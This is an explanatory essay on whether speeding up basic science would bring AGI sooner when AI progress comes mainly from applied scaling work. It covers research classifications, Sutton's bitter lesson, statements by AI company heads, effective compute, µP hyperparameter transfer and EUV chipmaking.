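# Does Basic Science Bring AGI Closer if AI Progress Is Mostly Applied Research?

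## What the question asks

Some foundations and government programmes try to make scientific research as a whole more productive. They fund trials of different ways to award grants, new kinds of research institute, or teams that repeat important experiments to check the results. When this works, discoveries come sooner in many fields. It is much less clear whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as skilled people, would also come sooner.

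Matt Clancy, an economist who led the innovation policy programme at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gave an illustrative example in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. Suppose that better peer review makes science progress 10% faster. After ten years, science is about a year ahead of where it would have been, and a discovery due in year ten arrives about eleven months early. AGI due in the same year would also arrive about eleven months early if it depends on science in general as much as a new vaccine does, but its date would not change if it depends on something else entirely. The difference matters to funders who are weighing the benefits of faster science against its risks. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) compares those benefits with the danger of engineered pandemics, and the balance may change if AGI comes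 first and helps with defence. Clancy left AI itself out of his model because companies outside academia drive it.

Part of the disagreement about the funder's question comes from loose words. "Science", "applied", "scaling" and "AGI" each cover several things.

### Kinds of research

The usual definitions come from the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, a handbook for statisticians who measure research spending. Basic research is experimental or theoretical work done mainly to learn about the foundations of phenomena, with no particular use in mind. Applied research is also original investigation, but it has a specific practical aim. Experimental development uses research and practical experience to make new products and processes or improve existing ones, and produces some new knowledge in the process. In the manual's computing examples, a study of the general properties of algorithms for handling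 large amounts of real-time data is basic research, a study of how spammers operate, done to reduce spam, is applied research, and a start-up that turns researchers' code into a marketing product is doing experimental development.

For doubtful cases, the OECD suggests asking how soon the results could be applied and how wide a range of fields could use them. By those tests, much of the work behind a leading AI model is development, because engineers take a method that already works and apply it at a larger scale. In discussions of AI, "applied research" usually includes development. That matters little here, since the dispute is about the difference between work done to understand something and work done to build a better system.

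That border is also blurry. The OECD warns against reading its categories as a sequence, because development can inform basic research and basic research can lead directly to a product. It also recognises "oriented" basic research, which has a general direction, such as energy saving, but no specific intended use.

Stokes (1997), in *Pasteur's Quadrant*, criticized the picture of research in an influential 1945 report by Vannevar Bush, the head of American wartime research. Bush had put basic research at one end of a line and applied research at the other, with technology flowing from the basic end. Stokes instead classified research by whether it seeks fundamental understanding and whether a practical use inspires it. Niels Bohr's work on the structure of the atom meets only the first criterion, and Thomas Edison's work on electric lighting meets only the second. Louis Pasteur's work meets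 both, since he wanted to understand microbes at the most basic level and studied them in spoiled wine and sick sheep. *Learning Sciences Research and Pasteur's Quadrant* points out that Stokes did not argue that funders should prefer work of Pasteur's kind.

A single project can also move between basic and applied research. *Pasteur's Quadrant*, an online essay that shares its title with Stokes's book, cites the transistor as a case where research cycled rapidly between the two. The same could happen in AI. A researcher who works out why large training runs become unstable, in order to prevent it, seeks both an explanation and a use, so calling the project "applied" does not rule out that it contains science.

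Whether research is basic or applied also doesn't depend on who employs the researcher. Stokes, in *Completing the Bush Model*, recounts how Irving Langmuir did fundamental research at General Electric. Langmuir became fascinated by the surfaces of electronic components the company manufactured, and he won a Nobel Prize for working out their physics. His work also laid the basis for patents that secured the company's market for years. Applied research can also happen outside companies. The OECD's examples include searching wild potato genomes for genes that resist blight, with the aim of hardier crops, and a plant scientist at a public university could do this without any firm taking part. So we can't infer how much of the work behind the leading AI models is basic from the fact that companies build them.

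### Three meanings of "science"

Someone who claims that science does or does not drive AI may mean academic science as a whole, which is everything that universities and publicly funded institutes do, in every field, basic or applied. The funder with the 10% improvement acts on science in this sense. Clancy notes that the life sciences make up a large part of academic science, and most life science work has no obvious bearing on AI.

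"Basic science" may instead mean basic research on machine learning, the study of algorithms that improve through exposure to data. This subject is narrow, but both university groups and company laboratories can research it.

Or it may mean an explanation of why deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, works as well as it does. This is a body of knowledge rather than an activity, and little of it exists so far. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a theory is forming. The theory, which the paper calls "learning mechanics" after mechanics in physics, is meant to predict measurable facts about training from first principles, such as how to choose the settings that engineers now tune by hand. The paper concedes that practitioners found today's methods largely by trial and error, and that theory plays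 little part in their daily work. It compares the situation to the steam engine, which came before thermodynamics and helped motivate it.

Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, describes the same imbalance in his philosophical essay *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*. In his account, AI researchers more often try things to see what works than set out to confirm a prediction. They can measure a system's performance on a standard test, change the system, and measure again, and this process produces improvement whether or not anybody can explain it.

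Research can fit one of these meanings without fitting another. A proof about why networks cope with unfamiliar inputs adds to understanding but may not change any product. Researchers may also find a training trick that raises performance without learning why it works. The claim that AI does not need science could therefore be true of explanatory theory but false of basic research on machine learning. Even if basic research on machine learning matters a great deal, a funder who improves universities across the board affects only the part of it that happens at universities or draws on what they produce.

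### The scaling paradigm

Nearly all leading AI systems are built on neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength, or "weights". To train a network, developers run examples through it, measure the error in the output, and use an algorithm that adjusts the weights to reduce the error. They repeat this over billions or trillions of examples. Most leading models use a design called the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism gives more influence to the most relevant parts of the input, such as the words that settle the meaning of a sentence. "Data" means the training examples, and "compute" means the calculations that training requires or the chips that perform them.

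The method is named after scaling laws, which describe how a network's error falls in a regular way as developers increase compute, data or model size. Researchers measure this error with a number called the loss. The simplest scaling law is L = a × C^(−b), where L is the loss, C is compute, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to experiments. If b were 0.05, for example, every tenfold increase in compute would cut the loss by about 11%. Nguyen stresses that the laws hold across many orders of magnitude, so a company can use cheaper runs to estimate the final loss of a very expensive one before paying for it, although researchers are still revising the laws' exact form. The loss measures only error, and which skills a model has at a given loss is a separate question.

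The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of general-purpose AI, divides training into two main stages. In pre-training, developers feed the network a vast and varied collection of text, images and other material. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model", which contains broad information but is not specialised for any task. In post-training, developers refine the model. They may train it further on examples from one domain, or use reinforcement learning, in which they reward good outputs and penalise bad ones. The reward can be based on human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, on whether the answer is correct.

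For most of the past decade, the gains came largely from bigger pre-training runs. Since January 2025, according to the same review, they have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute during use, which "reasoning" models spend on intermediate steps before answering.

That shift helps explain why people disagree about what would count as leaving the paradigm. Someone who takes "scaling" to mean ever larger pre-training runs can say the field has already left it. Someone who takes it to mean spending more compute on general learning methods sees reasoning models as part of the same paradigm. Others could define the paradigm by the transformer, so that a different network design would end it even if training stayed exactly the same.

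Nguyen himself draws much broader distinctions, between symbolic AI, in which systems followed explicit rules; classical statistical learning, which used models simple enough to allow mathematical guarantees; and deep learning. Even these categories partly overlap, since developers now connect language models to external software tools, which brings back some of the predictability of the symbolic approach.

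The claim that AGI needs a new paradigm is nearly trivial if "paradigm" is defined so narrowly that almost any good idea changes it, and very bold if the definition is so wide that only abandoning neural networks would count. A workable middle definition of the scaling paradigm is large neural networks, mostly transformers, that developers improve by adding compute, data and reinforcement learning. A more efficient form of attention or a new supply of training problems would fit within this paradigm, but a system that gained its main abilities in some way other than a large training run would not. One candidate is a system that kept learning from a modest amount of its own experience over months, which Nguyen lists among the things current systems cannot do. Reasonable people will still classify some hybrids differently.

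### AGI and effective compute

There is no agreed test for AGI either. Nguyen calls the term "overloaded" because people use it for a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, but also for economic upheaval and science-fiction scenarios. He adds that some researchers doubt it names a coherent concept at all. He cites a team that described GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, as an early and incomplete AGI. A year later Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, said AI systems were not even as smart as a house cat. He was thinking of planning and understanding the physical world, while the team was thinking of breadth of performance.

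Asking when AGI will arrive requires a definition that picks out a moment. The most useful one is an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. This standard is demanding, since a system can excel in exams and still fail at ordinary tasks that come up during a job. Forecasters differ on the exact test, such as how skilled the people in the comparison must be. An easier test would be met sooner, leaving less time for any change in science to take effect.

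Within the scaling paradigm there is a convenient unit for progress. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets a model reach the same performance with less compute. A better balance between the size of the model and the amount of data is one example. If a new method needs half the compute for the same result, it is worth as much as a doubling of the hardware. Effective compute combines the two:

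E = C × A

Here C is the physical compute used in a training run, and A is the accumulated gain from better methods, set to 1 in the starting year. A run with ten times the physical compute and methods five times as efficient has fifty times the effective compute.

*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the safety policy of the AI company Anthropic, quotes estimates that from about 2018 to May 2024 the compute in frontier training runs grew by a factor of 4.2 a year, and the efficiency of language-model algorithms by a factor of 2.8. Together, these make E grow nearly twelvefold a year. (Anthropic's own total was about 35-fold, because it included a further factor of about three.) Because the factors multiply, their shares of the growth are proportional to their logarithms. Log 2.8 divided by log 11.8 is about 0.42, so on these two figures better methods supplied roughly two fifths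 of the growth.

The formula is a simplification. Researchers don't observe A directly but infer it from how much extra compute would have brought the same benefit, and a method that helps a large training run may do little for a small one. E also measures progress only within one paradigm. If AGI requires a different method, even a thousandfold rise in E might not bring it any closer.

People take three positions on the funder's question. The first is that applied work on the current method will produce AGI, so faster basic science would hardly change the date. The second is that the current method may well last, but basic science still helps improve it, so faster science would make AGI arrive sooner. The third is that scaling cannot reach AGI, and the date depends on research that finds a method to replace it.

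## The case that AGI does not wait on basic science

Clancy's reason for leaving AI out of his report on science and engineered pandemics is a brief version of the view that AGI will arrive at about the same time however fast basic science moves. He was deciding what the report had to cover, not setting out to defend that view, and he dealt with AI in a footnote and a few passing remarks. He makes different claims in these remarks, and only one bears directly on whether faster science would bring AGI closer.

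### What Clancy said about AI

In the footnote, Clancy writes that major labs outside the traditional academic system currently drive the rate of progress in AI, while fundamental advances in the life sciences still come mostly from inside it. He told 80,000 Hours in an interview that AI is "not primarily driven by academic science", which is a slightly different claim because it concerns what the work depends on rather than who does it.

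Clancy goes further later in the report, asking whether it may already be too late for slower science to prevent engineered pandemics. It would be too late if the published literature already contained all the necessary biology and AI kept improving until bad actors could use that biology. That scenario requires AI progress not to be "constrained by basic science", which Clancy thinks is arguably true at present. This condition could hold even if AI companies use a good deal of basic science, as long as having more of it would not help them. A bakery, similarly, uses water but would not bake more bread if the water company doubled the supply.

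All these remarks date from 2024 or earlier and describe the situation at the time. Clancy does not predict that it will last until AGI.

### Four premises

Getting from Clancy's remarks to a conclusion about the date of AGI takes four premises:

1. The scaling paradigm is enough to reach AGI.
2. Progress within the scaling paradigm comes from more compute and from applied work.
3. That applied work draws little on new basic science.
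4. AI companies would soon make for themselves any basic discovery that the work does need.

If all four are true, faster basic science would hardly change when AGI arrives. A university discovery would only occasionally give the companies something they lacked, and even then it would save them only the short time they would have needed to find it themselves.

Clancy asserts something close to premise 2 when he says that major labs drive the pace, although he does not say how much of their work is applied. His remark that basic science does not constrain AI is a hedged version of premise 3. He does not state the other two premises.

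He was describing the present, so he didn't have to claim that the scaling paradigm is enough for AGI. An argument about when AGI will arrive does depend on that claim, because if the current method stalled in 2029, we could infer little about the following years from what drove progress in 2024.

The argument also needs premise 4, because a single missing discovery can hold up a whole technology. Clancy told 80,000 Hours that some technologies cannot be invented until somebody understands the underlying science. Anyone who thinks AI is different has to believe that the necessary science already exists or that the companies can supply whatever is missing. Clancy may not accept the full argument. In the same interview, he doubted that AGI would arrive as a single, distinct event, and if it arrives gradually, there is no exact date for science to change.

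### Sutton's bitter lesson

The best-known support for premise 2 is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a two-page essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton looked back over seventy years of AI research and concluded that general methods that make use of computation are the most effective in the end, by a large margin.

His explanation starts from the falling price of computation. Researchers tend to work as if the computation available to them will stay fixed. If it did, the main way to improve a program would be to build in what people know about the task. But far more computation becomes available in slightly more time than a typical research project takes.

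Suppose a team spends three years writing expert knowledge into a program, and this helps as much as eight times the compute would. If the price of compute halves every eighteen months, a rival with a general method can afford four times the compute by the end of the project. Eighteen months later the rival can afford eight times the compute, and from then on it is ahead. Sutton adds that built-in knowledge tends to complicate a program, so the program benefits less from extra compute.

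He gives four cases:

- **Chess.** The program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search through possible moves. Most computer-chess researchers had been trying to capture human understanding of the game, and the result dismayed them.
- **Go.** The same thing happened about twenty years later. Search won again, this time with the help of programs that learned to judge positions by playing against themselves.
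- **Speech recognition.** In a competition in the 1970s sponsored by DARPA, the American defence research agency, some entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Statistical methods that did much more computation beat them. Deep learning later went further in the same direction.
- **Computer vision.** Researchers once wrote programs to look for edges and simple solid shapes. They have discarded those methods in favour of neural networks with very little built in.

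In each case, Sutton says, adding human knowledge helped at first and satisfied the researchers, but later stopped helping and even held back progress. The breakthrough came from scaling up search or learning.

This is good evidence that compute matters more than AI researchers used to think, but weaker evidence about the role of basic science. The knowledge that proved less useful was knowledge about chess, phonemes or the edges of objects. The methods that worked better also came from research, since somebody had to work out how a program could learn from playing itself. Sutton ends by asking for more research on general methods that can discover the complexity of the world on their own, and some of that would count as basic research on machine learning.

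A defender of the argument can reply that researchers have now found the general methods and only need to supply them with compute and data. But this reply assumes premise 1, and Sutton's history gives some reason to doubt that premise, because it shows that a method that wins by scaling can later be overtaken. Statistical methods won in speech recognition, but then deep learning, which used more computation and less human knowledge, overtook them.

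Sutton himself now doubts that large language models are the right method to scale. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told him in *Richard Sutton* (2025) that people use the essay to justify scaling them up, Sutton called it an interesting question whether they are a case of the bitter lesson at all. He said they use massive computation but are also a way of putting in a great deal of human knowledge, and the internet holds only so much text. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of the bitter lesson.

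Patel asked why a language model could not be the starting point for learning from experience. Sutton answered that nothing ruled it out in principle, but that the approach had turned out badly in every earlier case. He speculated that this was because people became locked into the approach based on human knowledge.

So Sutton still believes in computation but rejects premise 1. A defender can still accept his history and disagree with his forecast. Reinforcement learning on top of language models already moves partway from imitating human text towards learning by trial and error, though Sutton did not think this was enough.

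### What the heads of AI companies say

The idea that scale might be enough was once unpopular. Before the 2020s, most AI researchers looked for progress in new network designs, according to Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). OpenAI's GPT-3, announced in May 2020, changed many minds. It was more than ten times larger than any earlier neural network, and the online essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* records that the benefits of size continued, though many people had expected them to run out.

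Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, had come to this view earlier. In February 2026 he told Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), that he still held the hypothesis he had set out in a 2017 document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". It holds that clever techniques and new methods do not matter very much, and that only a few things do. He recalled seven:

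1. The amount of compute.
2. The amount of data.
3. The quality and breadth of the data.
4. The length of training.
5. A training objective that can scale almost without limit, such as predicting text or reaching a goal.
6. Normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network within a workable range.
7. Conditioning, which serves the same purpose of keeping the calculation stable. (Amodei mentioned these last two together.)

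Amodei said that reinforcement learning now scales as pre-training does. On mathematics contests, a model's score rises linearly with the logarithm of training time, and Anthropic sees the same pattern on many other kinds of tasks. When he first saw scaling in 2019, he thought there was perhaps an even chance that it would lead to something like AGI. He now sees a 90% chance of reaching what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. His remaining doubts are partly about outside shocks, such as a war over Taiwan, and partly about tasks whose success is hard to check, such as making a fundamental scientific discovery or writing a novel.

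Amodei also discussed a puzzle that basic research might be expected to solve, which is why language models train on trillions of tokens, or pieces of words, while people learn from far fewer words. He agreed that the difference is real but guessed that it probably does not matter. He suggested that pre-training may do part of what evolution did for the human brain, so comparing it with one person's lifetime of learning would be misleading. If he is right, explaining how people learn from so little would be good science but would not bring AGI closer.

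Amodei's list includes more than compute. A company can buy chips and run them for longer, but it has to discover which data and which objective work. He gave an example from OpenAI's GPT series. The first model, GPT-1, was trained on a narrow collection of fiction and handled other kinds of text poorly. Models began to generalise only when developers trained them on a broad sample of the internet, as they did for GPT-2. This still fits the argument quite well, because a company made the discovery by building models and seeing what happened.

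Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, has made similar claims in fewer words. In an essay called *The Intelligence Age* he wrote that deep learning worked and "got predictably better with scale". In February 2025 he added a rough formula, which PC Gamer's *In a mere decade everyone on earth will be capable of accomplishing...* quotes. A model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and those resources are chiefly compute and data. Written out, this is

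I ≈ k × log R

where I is intelligence, R is resources and k is a constant. If a tenfold increase in resources brings one step of improvement, the next step of the same size takes another tenfold increase, and the two together take a hundredfold.

Scaling is an expensive way to make progress. Forethought calculates that, under the scaling law OpenAI published in 2020, halving a model's error took about a million times as much compute. The law's exponent was only 0.05, so the compute had to double 20 times. Scaling still appealed to people like Amodei because there was so much room to spend more. A large company could afford even a training run thousands of times larger than any before it, and the run could be worth the price if the result replaced a large part of human labour.

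Premise 1 therefore has to mean that the method will reach AGI before the companies run short of money, electricity, chips or data, not just that it would get there with unlimited resources.

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, does not quite accept premise 1. In December 2025, Business Insider reported that he said companies must push the scaling of current systems "to the maximum", and that scaling "could be the entirety of the AGI system". But he suspected that one or two other breakthroughs would be necessary. Stellar Moments' *Demis Hassabis* (2026) reports the same estimate in its summary of a podcast appearance he made the following month.

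He told Big Technology, a technology news outlet, that he was sure large foundation models, the general-purpose models that companies now scale up, would be the key component of AGI, but he doubted whether they would be the only one. He also said that scaling itself involves innovation. In a conversation with the mathematician and broadcaster Hannah Fry, transcribed in Versolexis' *The Future of Intelligence*, he says his company splits its effort about equally between scaling and innovation, and he bets that AGI will take both.

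These men know things about their own systems that outsiders do not, so their opinions are some evidence. They also have money at stake. Amodei and Altman need investors to pay for enormous amounts of compute, and Hassabis presents Google's large research staff as an advantage over its rivals. They disagree mostly about premise 1. All three treat scale as a main driver of progress, which supports premise 2, but none of these statements directly addresses whether their companies' work depends on discoveries made at universities.

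### Is work outside academia applied?

Clancy says in a footnote that AI progress happens outside academia. But research outside academia can be basic, as Langmuir's was at General Electric, so where AI progress happens does not show that it is applied, or that basic science does not matter to it.

According to a summary of a Bloomberg interview by Stellar Moments, Hassabis said that Google DeepMind had invented about 90% of the breakthroughs on which the modern AI industry relies. The figure is secondhand and favorable to his own company, but even a much lower one would mean that important new ideas in AI can come from a corporate laboratory. Some of that work may have been basic research, though, so the fact that a company did it does not show that AI could have advanced without basic research.

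A defender can answer that the funder cares mainly about where discoveries happen. A foundation that improves peer review at universities does not change how Google DeepMind chooses its projects. If the important discoveries happen inside companies, the foundation's grants will not speed them up, whether the research is basic or applied.

This is a good answer, but the argument now shows at most that faster academic science would not bring AGI closer. Faster basic research at an AI company might still do so.

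The effect on AI also depends on how the funder tries to speed up science. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Clancy gave the example of easing immigration for highly skilled people, which lawmakers could not restrict to approved research projects. Some of those immigrants might work for AI companies. Reforming university grant committees would not have that direct effect, even though it might speed up academic science just as much.

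### A small share can have a large effect

Even if 95% of the work behind a new model were applied, it would not follow that extra basic research has little effect.

An AI lab might have a hundred researchers, with five looking for new findings and ninety-five turning findings into better models. Each improvement starts from one finding, and the lab makes twenty findings a year but could develop forty. If the five researchers doubled their output, the number of improvements would double too. If the same lab instead had a backlog of two hundred findings and could develop only twenty a year, it could stop looking for new ones for ten years and improve its models just as fast. In both cases 95% of the researchers do applied work, but extra basic research would speed up progress only in the first.

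The defender answers that AI companies are like the lab with the backlog. They already have more promising ideas than they can test at full scale, so a new one has to wait to be tested. Clancy makes much the same point when he says that basic science "arguably" does not constrain AI, but he offers no measurements. Whether he is right depends on what limits AI research.

Another problem with judging by shares is that the most useful inputs may not look like AI research. Clancy told 80,000 Hours that large language models were made possible by video games, which created a demand for cheap chips that perform many calculations in parallel, and by the web, which gathered a vast amount of text in one place. He was illustrating how hard it is to foresee what a technology will lead to, and the same difficulty applies to AI's future inputs. A tally of spending on AI research in 2000 would have left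 out both video games and the web.

However, the example does not show that AI depends on basic science. Games companies wanted better graphics, and people put text on the web for their own reasons. A defender could say that AI got what it needed from commerce and ordinary life, and may well again.

Scaling needed more than compute and data. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) argues that smooth improvement over many orders of magnitude appeared only after researchers had eased certain bottlenecks. The training objective of predicting the next token is one of the things that make this improvement possible. A model cannot do well at it through a trick that teaches it nothing useful for prediction. A well-chosen objective costs very little compared with a data centre, but without one, training in that data centre might achieve much less. Amodei also includes the objective among his seven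 factors.

It suggests that scale alone does not fully explain past progress. When AGI arrives depends on whether similar bottlenecks lie ahead and whether applied researchers can remove them. Those who think AGI need not wait for basic science can point out that applied researchers have so far done well by trial and error, without much theory.

### Would companies find it anyway?

If some new basic science turns out to be necessary, the argument rests on premise 4, that companies would soon find it themselves. The sooner they would find it, the less a university discovery can help. Suppose a university group makes a discovery in 2028 that an AI company would otherwise have made in 2029. The discovery can bring AGI forward by a year at most, and by less if something else is also holding AGI back. If no company would have made it until 2040, it could bring AGI forward by up to 12 years.

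Companies have a motive to look for a better learning method themselves. Forethought notes that the poor returns to compute may mean a much better one exists. Whoever found it could run it immediately on the industry's existing data centres, so it would be odd for companies to wait for a university to find it. Hassabis says Google DeepMind is already looking.

Companies have less motive to pay for discoveries that rivals can easily copy, because they get only part of the benefit. This is one of the standard reasons for governments to fund basic research. Companies also look mainly where they expect to find something useful, and some useful discoveries come by chance. Clancy told 80,000 Hours that penicillin came from a stray fungus and Teflon from work on refrigeration. An AI company can hire people to study neural networks, but it cannot repeat all of biology and physics in case something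 there helps. Companies do make some chance discoveries, though. The chemist who discovered Teflon worked for DuPont.

So premise 4 is most plausible for research close to the companies' own products, such as how to keep a large training run stable, and least plausible for an unexpected discovery in a distant field. But that kind of discovery is also the least likely to be needed for AGI.

If premise 1 is false, premise 4 can still support much of the argument. Suppose Hassabis is right that AGI needs one or two more breakthroughs. If researchers at his company or another would make them as early as any university, better peer review would not change when AGI arrives. Someone who no longer expects scaling alone to produce AGI can therefore still agree with Clancy that AI belongs in a different category from academic science. But it is hard to know how long companies would have taken to make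 a breakthrough that a university group published first, because nobody can observe what they would have done without that publication.

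## The case that science matters even under scaling

If scaling can reach AGI, then AGI arrives when effective compute, E = C × A, gets large enough, and science can bring that date forward by making C or A grow faster. Research on how networks learn can improve the methods, A. Research in physics and materials can make chips cheaper, so the same money buys more physical compute, C. Universities also train the people who work on methods and chips, and discoveries made for other purposes sometimes help.

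### Choosing settings without trial and error

Before training a network, developers have to choose its hyperparameters, the settings that the network does not learn for itself. The most important is the learning rate, which controls how far each weight moves in response to an error. A rate that is too high makes training unstable and can make it fail altogether, while one that is too low slows learning and wastes compute. Training the largest models many times to find the best rate is too expensive, so developers would like to tune a small model and copy its settings to the large one.

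Training settings copied from a small model ordinarily do not work on a larger one. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, trained simple image-recognition networks with layers from 256 to 8,192 units wide. The best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten over that range, and the best value for the narrowest network made the widest one perform very badly or fail to train. Training also broke down when they gave a translation model the settings from a version a quarter as wide.

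The trouble comes from the way a unit adds up its inputs. In a layer 8,192 units wide, each unit typically adds 8,192 terms, each of them an input multiplied by a weight. The weights are random at first, so positive and negative terms mostly cancel, and the typical size of the total grows only with the square root of the width. Training changes this, because the algorithm moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error. The changes line up with the inputs, and their effects add up instead of cancelling. With Adam, a training algorithm common in language models, the effect of one step on the total therefore grows in proportion to the width. A step that suits a layer of 256 units is about 32 times too large for a layer of 8,192. (The image networks used a different algorithm, so their best learning rate shifted by a different amount.)

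Dividing the learning rate by 32 everywhere would leave a language model's first layer hardly learning. This layer is an embedding, a table that converts each token into a list of numbers. The model only looks up a row in this table and does not add anything across the width, so the original learning rate was already about right for it. Any single learning rate is too high for some layers of a wide network or too low for others.

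The solution is a set of rules called the maximal update parametrization, or µP, which treats each kind of layer separately. With Adam, the learning rate of the hidden layers is inversely proportional to the width, while the embedding layer's stays the same. µP also starts the output layer with smaller random weights and changes the scaling inside the attention mechanism. Attention compares two lists of d numbers by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. The usual design divides the total by √d, which is right if the products mostly cancel, but during training they stop cancelling, so µP divides by d instead. Under these rules, the best learning rate stays nearly constant as the model gets wider, so a developer can copy it from a small version.

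These rules came from mathematics. Theorists had been studying imaginary networks of infinite width because they are easier to analyse than real ones. But in one well-known version of the theory, which a group centred on the Swiss university EPFL published in 2018, the network does not learn new features from its data. Yang and Hu looked for rules that would make every layer of an infinitely wide network learn as much as possible, and found µP. Tests on realistic models came afterwards, in collaboration with OpenAI, according to Microsoft's *µTransfer*, a plain-language account of the work. Nguyen counts this theory and scaling laws among the few frameworks in deep learning that can predict results far outside the conditions in which researchers tested them.

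### How much the theory saves

Yang and colleagues tried 256 combinations of settings on a model with 13 million parameters, or adjustable numbers, and copied the best to BERT-large, a language model with 350 million. The search used about as much compute as training BERT-large once, while trying all 256 combinations at full size would have used 256 times as much. The resulting model outperformed the published version. For a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters, they tuned the settings on a model 168 times smaller, using 7% as much compute as the final training run. The resulting model performed about as well overall as a GPT-3 model twice its size.

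However, the researchers acknowledge flaws in the GPT-3 comparison. They retrained the original model as a baseline but mistakenly gave it a different form of attention. They also used more precise arithmetic for the new model because it kept having numerical problems. These differences may account for some of the improvement.

Even at face value, the gain would not bring AGI much closer. Training a model of twice the size on the same data takes about twice the compute. By the estimates quoted earlier, effective compute grew nearly twelvefold a year between 2018 and 2024, so a doubling took log 2 / log 11.8 ≈ 0.28 years, or roughly three and a half months.

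Later work has found smaller gains. *µP* originally carried settings across width, and *Don't be lazy* (2025) introduced a version that also carries them across depth, the number of layers. In models with 1.9 billion parameters, the new version matched µP's performance with 11.8% less compute when the models had the most efficient shape, and with 34.4% less when they had 179 layers.

In *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration*, Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues at Apple (2025) extended the rules to training length and batch size, the amount of data the network processes between adjustments. They also tuned 13 kinds of component separately. At 50 million parameters, a model with one shared set of values needed 2.3 times as much training to match one tuned this way. When they copied the settings to a run with about 600 times the compute, the speed-up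 was 1.32-fold. At the same growth rate, that equals about six weeks of progress.

### Whether leading developers use it

The leading companies publish little about how they choose their settings. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that extensive tuning was not feasible for such a large run, so the company developed methods that behave predictably across scales. These let it predict some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the compute. µP was plausibly among these methods, since several OpenAI researchers had worked on *Tensor Programs V* the year before, but the report's description is too general to confirm it.

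Meta developed a technique called MetaP for its Llama 4 models. MetaP sets each layer's learning rate and initial weight scale, and Meta found that the chosen values carried over to different widths, depths, batch sizes and amounts of training data. µP controls the same two settings, although Meta's description of MetaP does not credit it.

The best-documented recent use of µP is at Kakao, a South Korean internet company. In *Let's Scale Step by Step*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) used it to choose the learning rate for a 155-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens. The model is a "mixture of experts", which means each token passes through only a few of its many sub-networks. µP does not specify how the learning rate should change with the amount of training data, so they measured the best value in short runs of a small model and extrapolated the trend.

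Their small runs used about 1% as much compute as the main run. Without µP, a realistic alternative would have been to vary the size of the small models as well, which they estimate would have required nearly five times as much compute for the search. The extra compute is still less than 4% of the main run's, so theory looks much less valuable when the alternative is a few more small runs than when it is hundreds of full-size ones.

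### Would trial and error have done as well?

Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, tested that alternative directly. They trained models of four sizes, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, and fitted a formula to the best learning rates:

η = 38.46 × N^(−0.222) × D^(−0.351)

Here η is the learning rate, N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data. Doubling the size of the model lowers the best learning rate by about 14%, and doubling the data lowers it by about 22%. The formula does not explain why the best rate falls. When the researchers trained models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters, those that used the formula did consistently better on tests of knowledge than those that used µP.

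They also found no significant benefit from giving each part of the network its own learning rate. That seems to conflict with the speed-up at Apple, but Mlodozeniec and colleagues also tuned several other settings, which could account for the difference.

Even where µP works, the original theory may not fully explain why. Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, point out that µP's derivation assumes conditions that don't hold in real training, such as a fixed amount of data as the network grows. They tested all 16 combinations of the four changes µP makes to the usual design and found that nearly all the benefit came from the higher learning rate in the embedding. Developers also often shrink all the weights slightly at each step, which is called weight decay. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning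 Rate Transfer* (2025) reports that copying the learning rate works well only if the strength of this shrinking does not depend on the learning rate.

New model designs cause further problems. *How to Scale Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports that µP does not reliably improve mixture-of-experts models as they grow, and derives a replacement. Kim and colleagues had more success, finding that the best learning rate stayed the same as they made a mixture-of-experts model up to eight times wider.

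The theory behind µP narrowed the search for what to adjust, even though it did not get everything right. It showed why the embedding's learning rate should not fall as the network gets wider. In principle, a patient engineer could probably have found the useful part of µP without the theory by raising that one learning rate, but it was one of many things they might have adjusted.

The bigger difficulty for the funder is that the main step toward µP was theoretical research inside companies. Yang and colleagues were all at Microsoft or OpenAI. They drew on public mathematics and on academic research about infinitely wide networks, so a faster university system might have produced µP somewhat sooner.

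### From physics to chips

Scaling also depends on chips, whose reliance on publicly funded science is much easier to see. Manufacturers make chips by using light to project a pattern onto a disc of silicon. Light with a shorter wavelength can produce finer patterns, so more transistors fit on each chip. The most advanced factories use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, less than a tenth of the 193 nanometres used in the previous generation of machines.

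Ordinary lenses absorb EUV light, so the machines need mirrors made of dozens of alternating layers, each a few nanometres thick. Physicists developed such mirrors in the 1970s and 1980s, partly for telescopes that observe X-rays from space. In 1986, Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT reported using them to project a pattern. American national laboratories also worked on the technique. Government support declined in the 1990s, and in 1997 a group of companies led by Intel began paying the laboratories to continue. The Dutch company ASML turned the technique into a commercial machine. Chipmakers began large-scale production with it around 2019, and Nvidia's H100, a chip that companies bought in huge numbers to train language models, followed in 2022.

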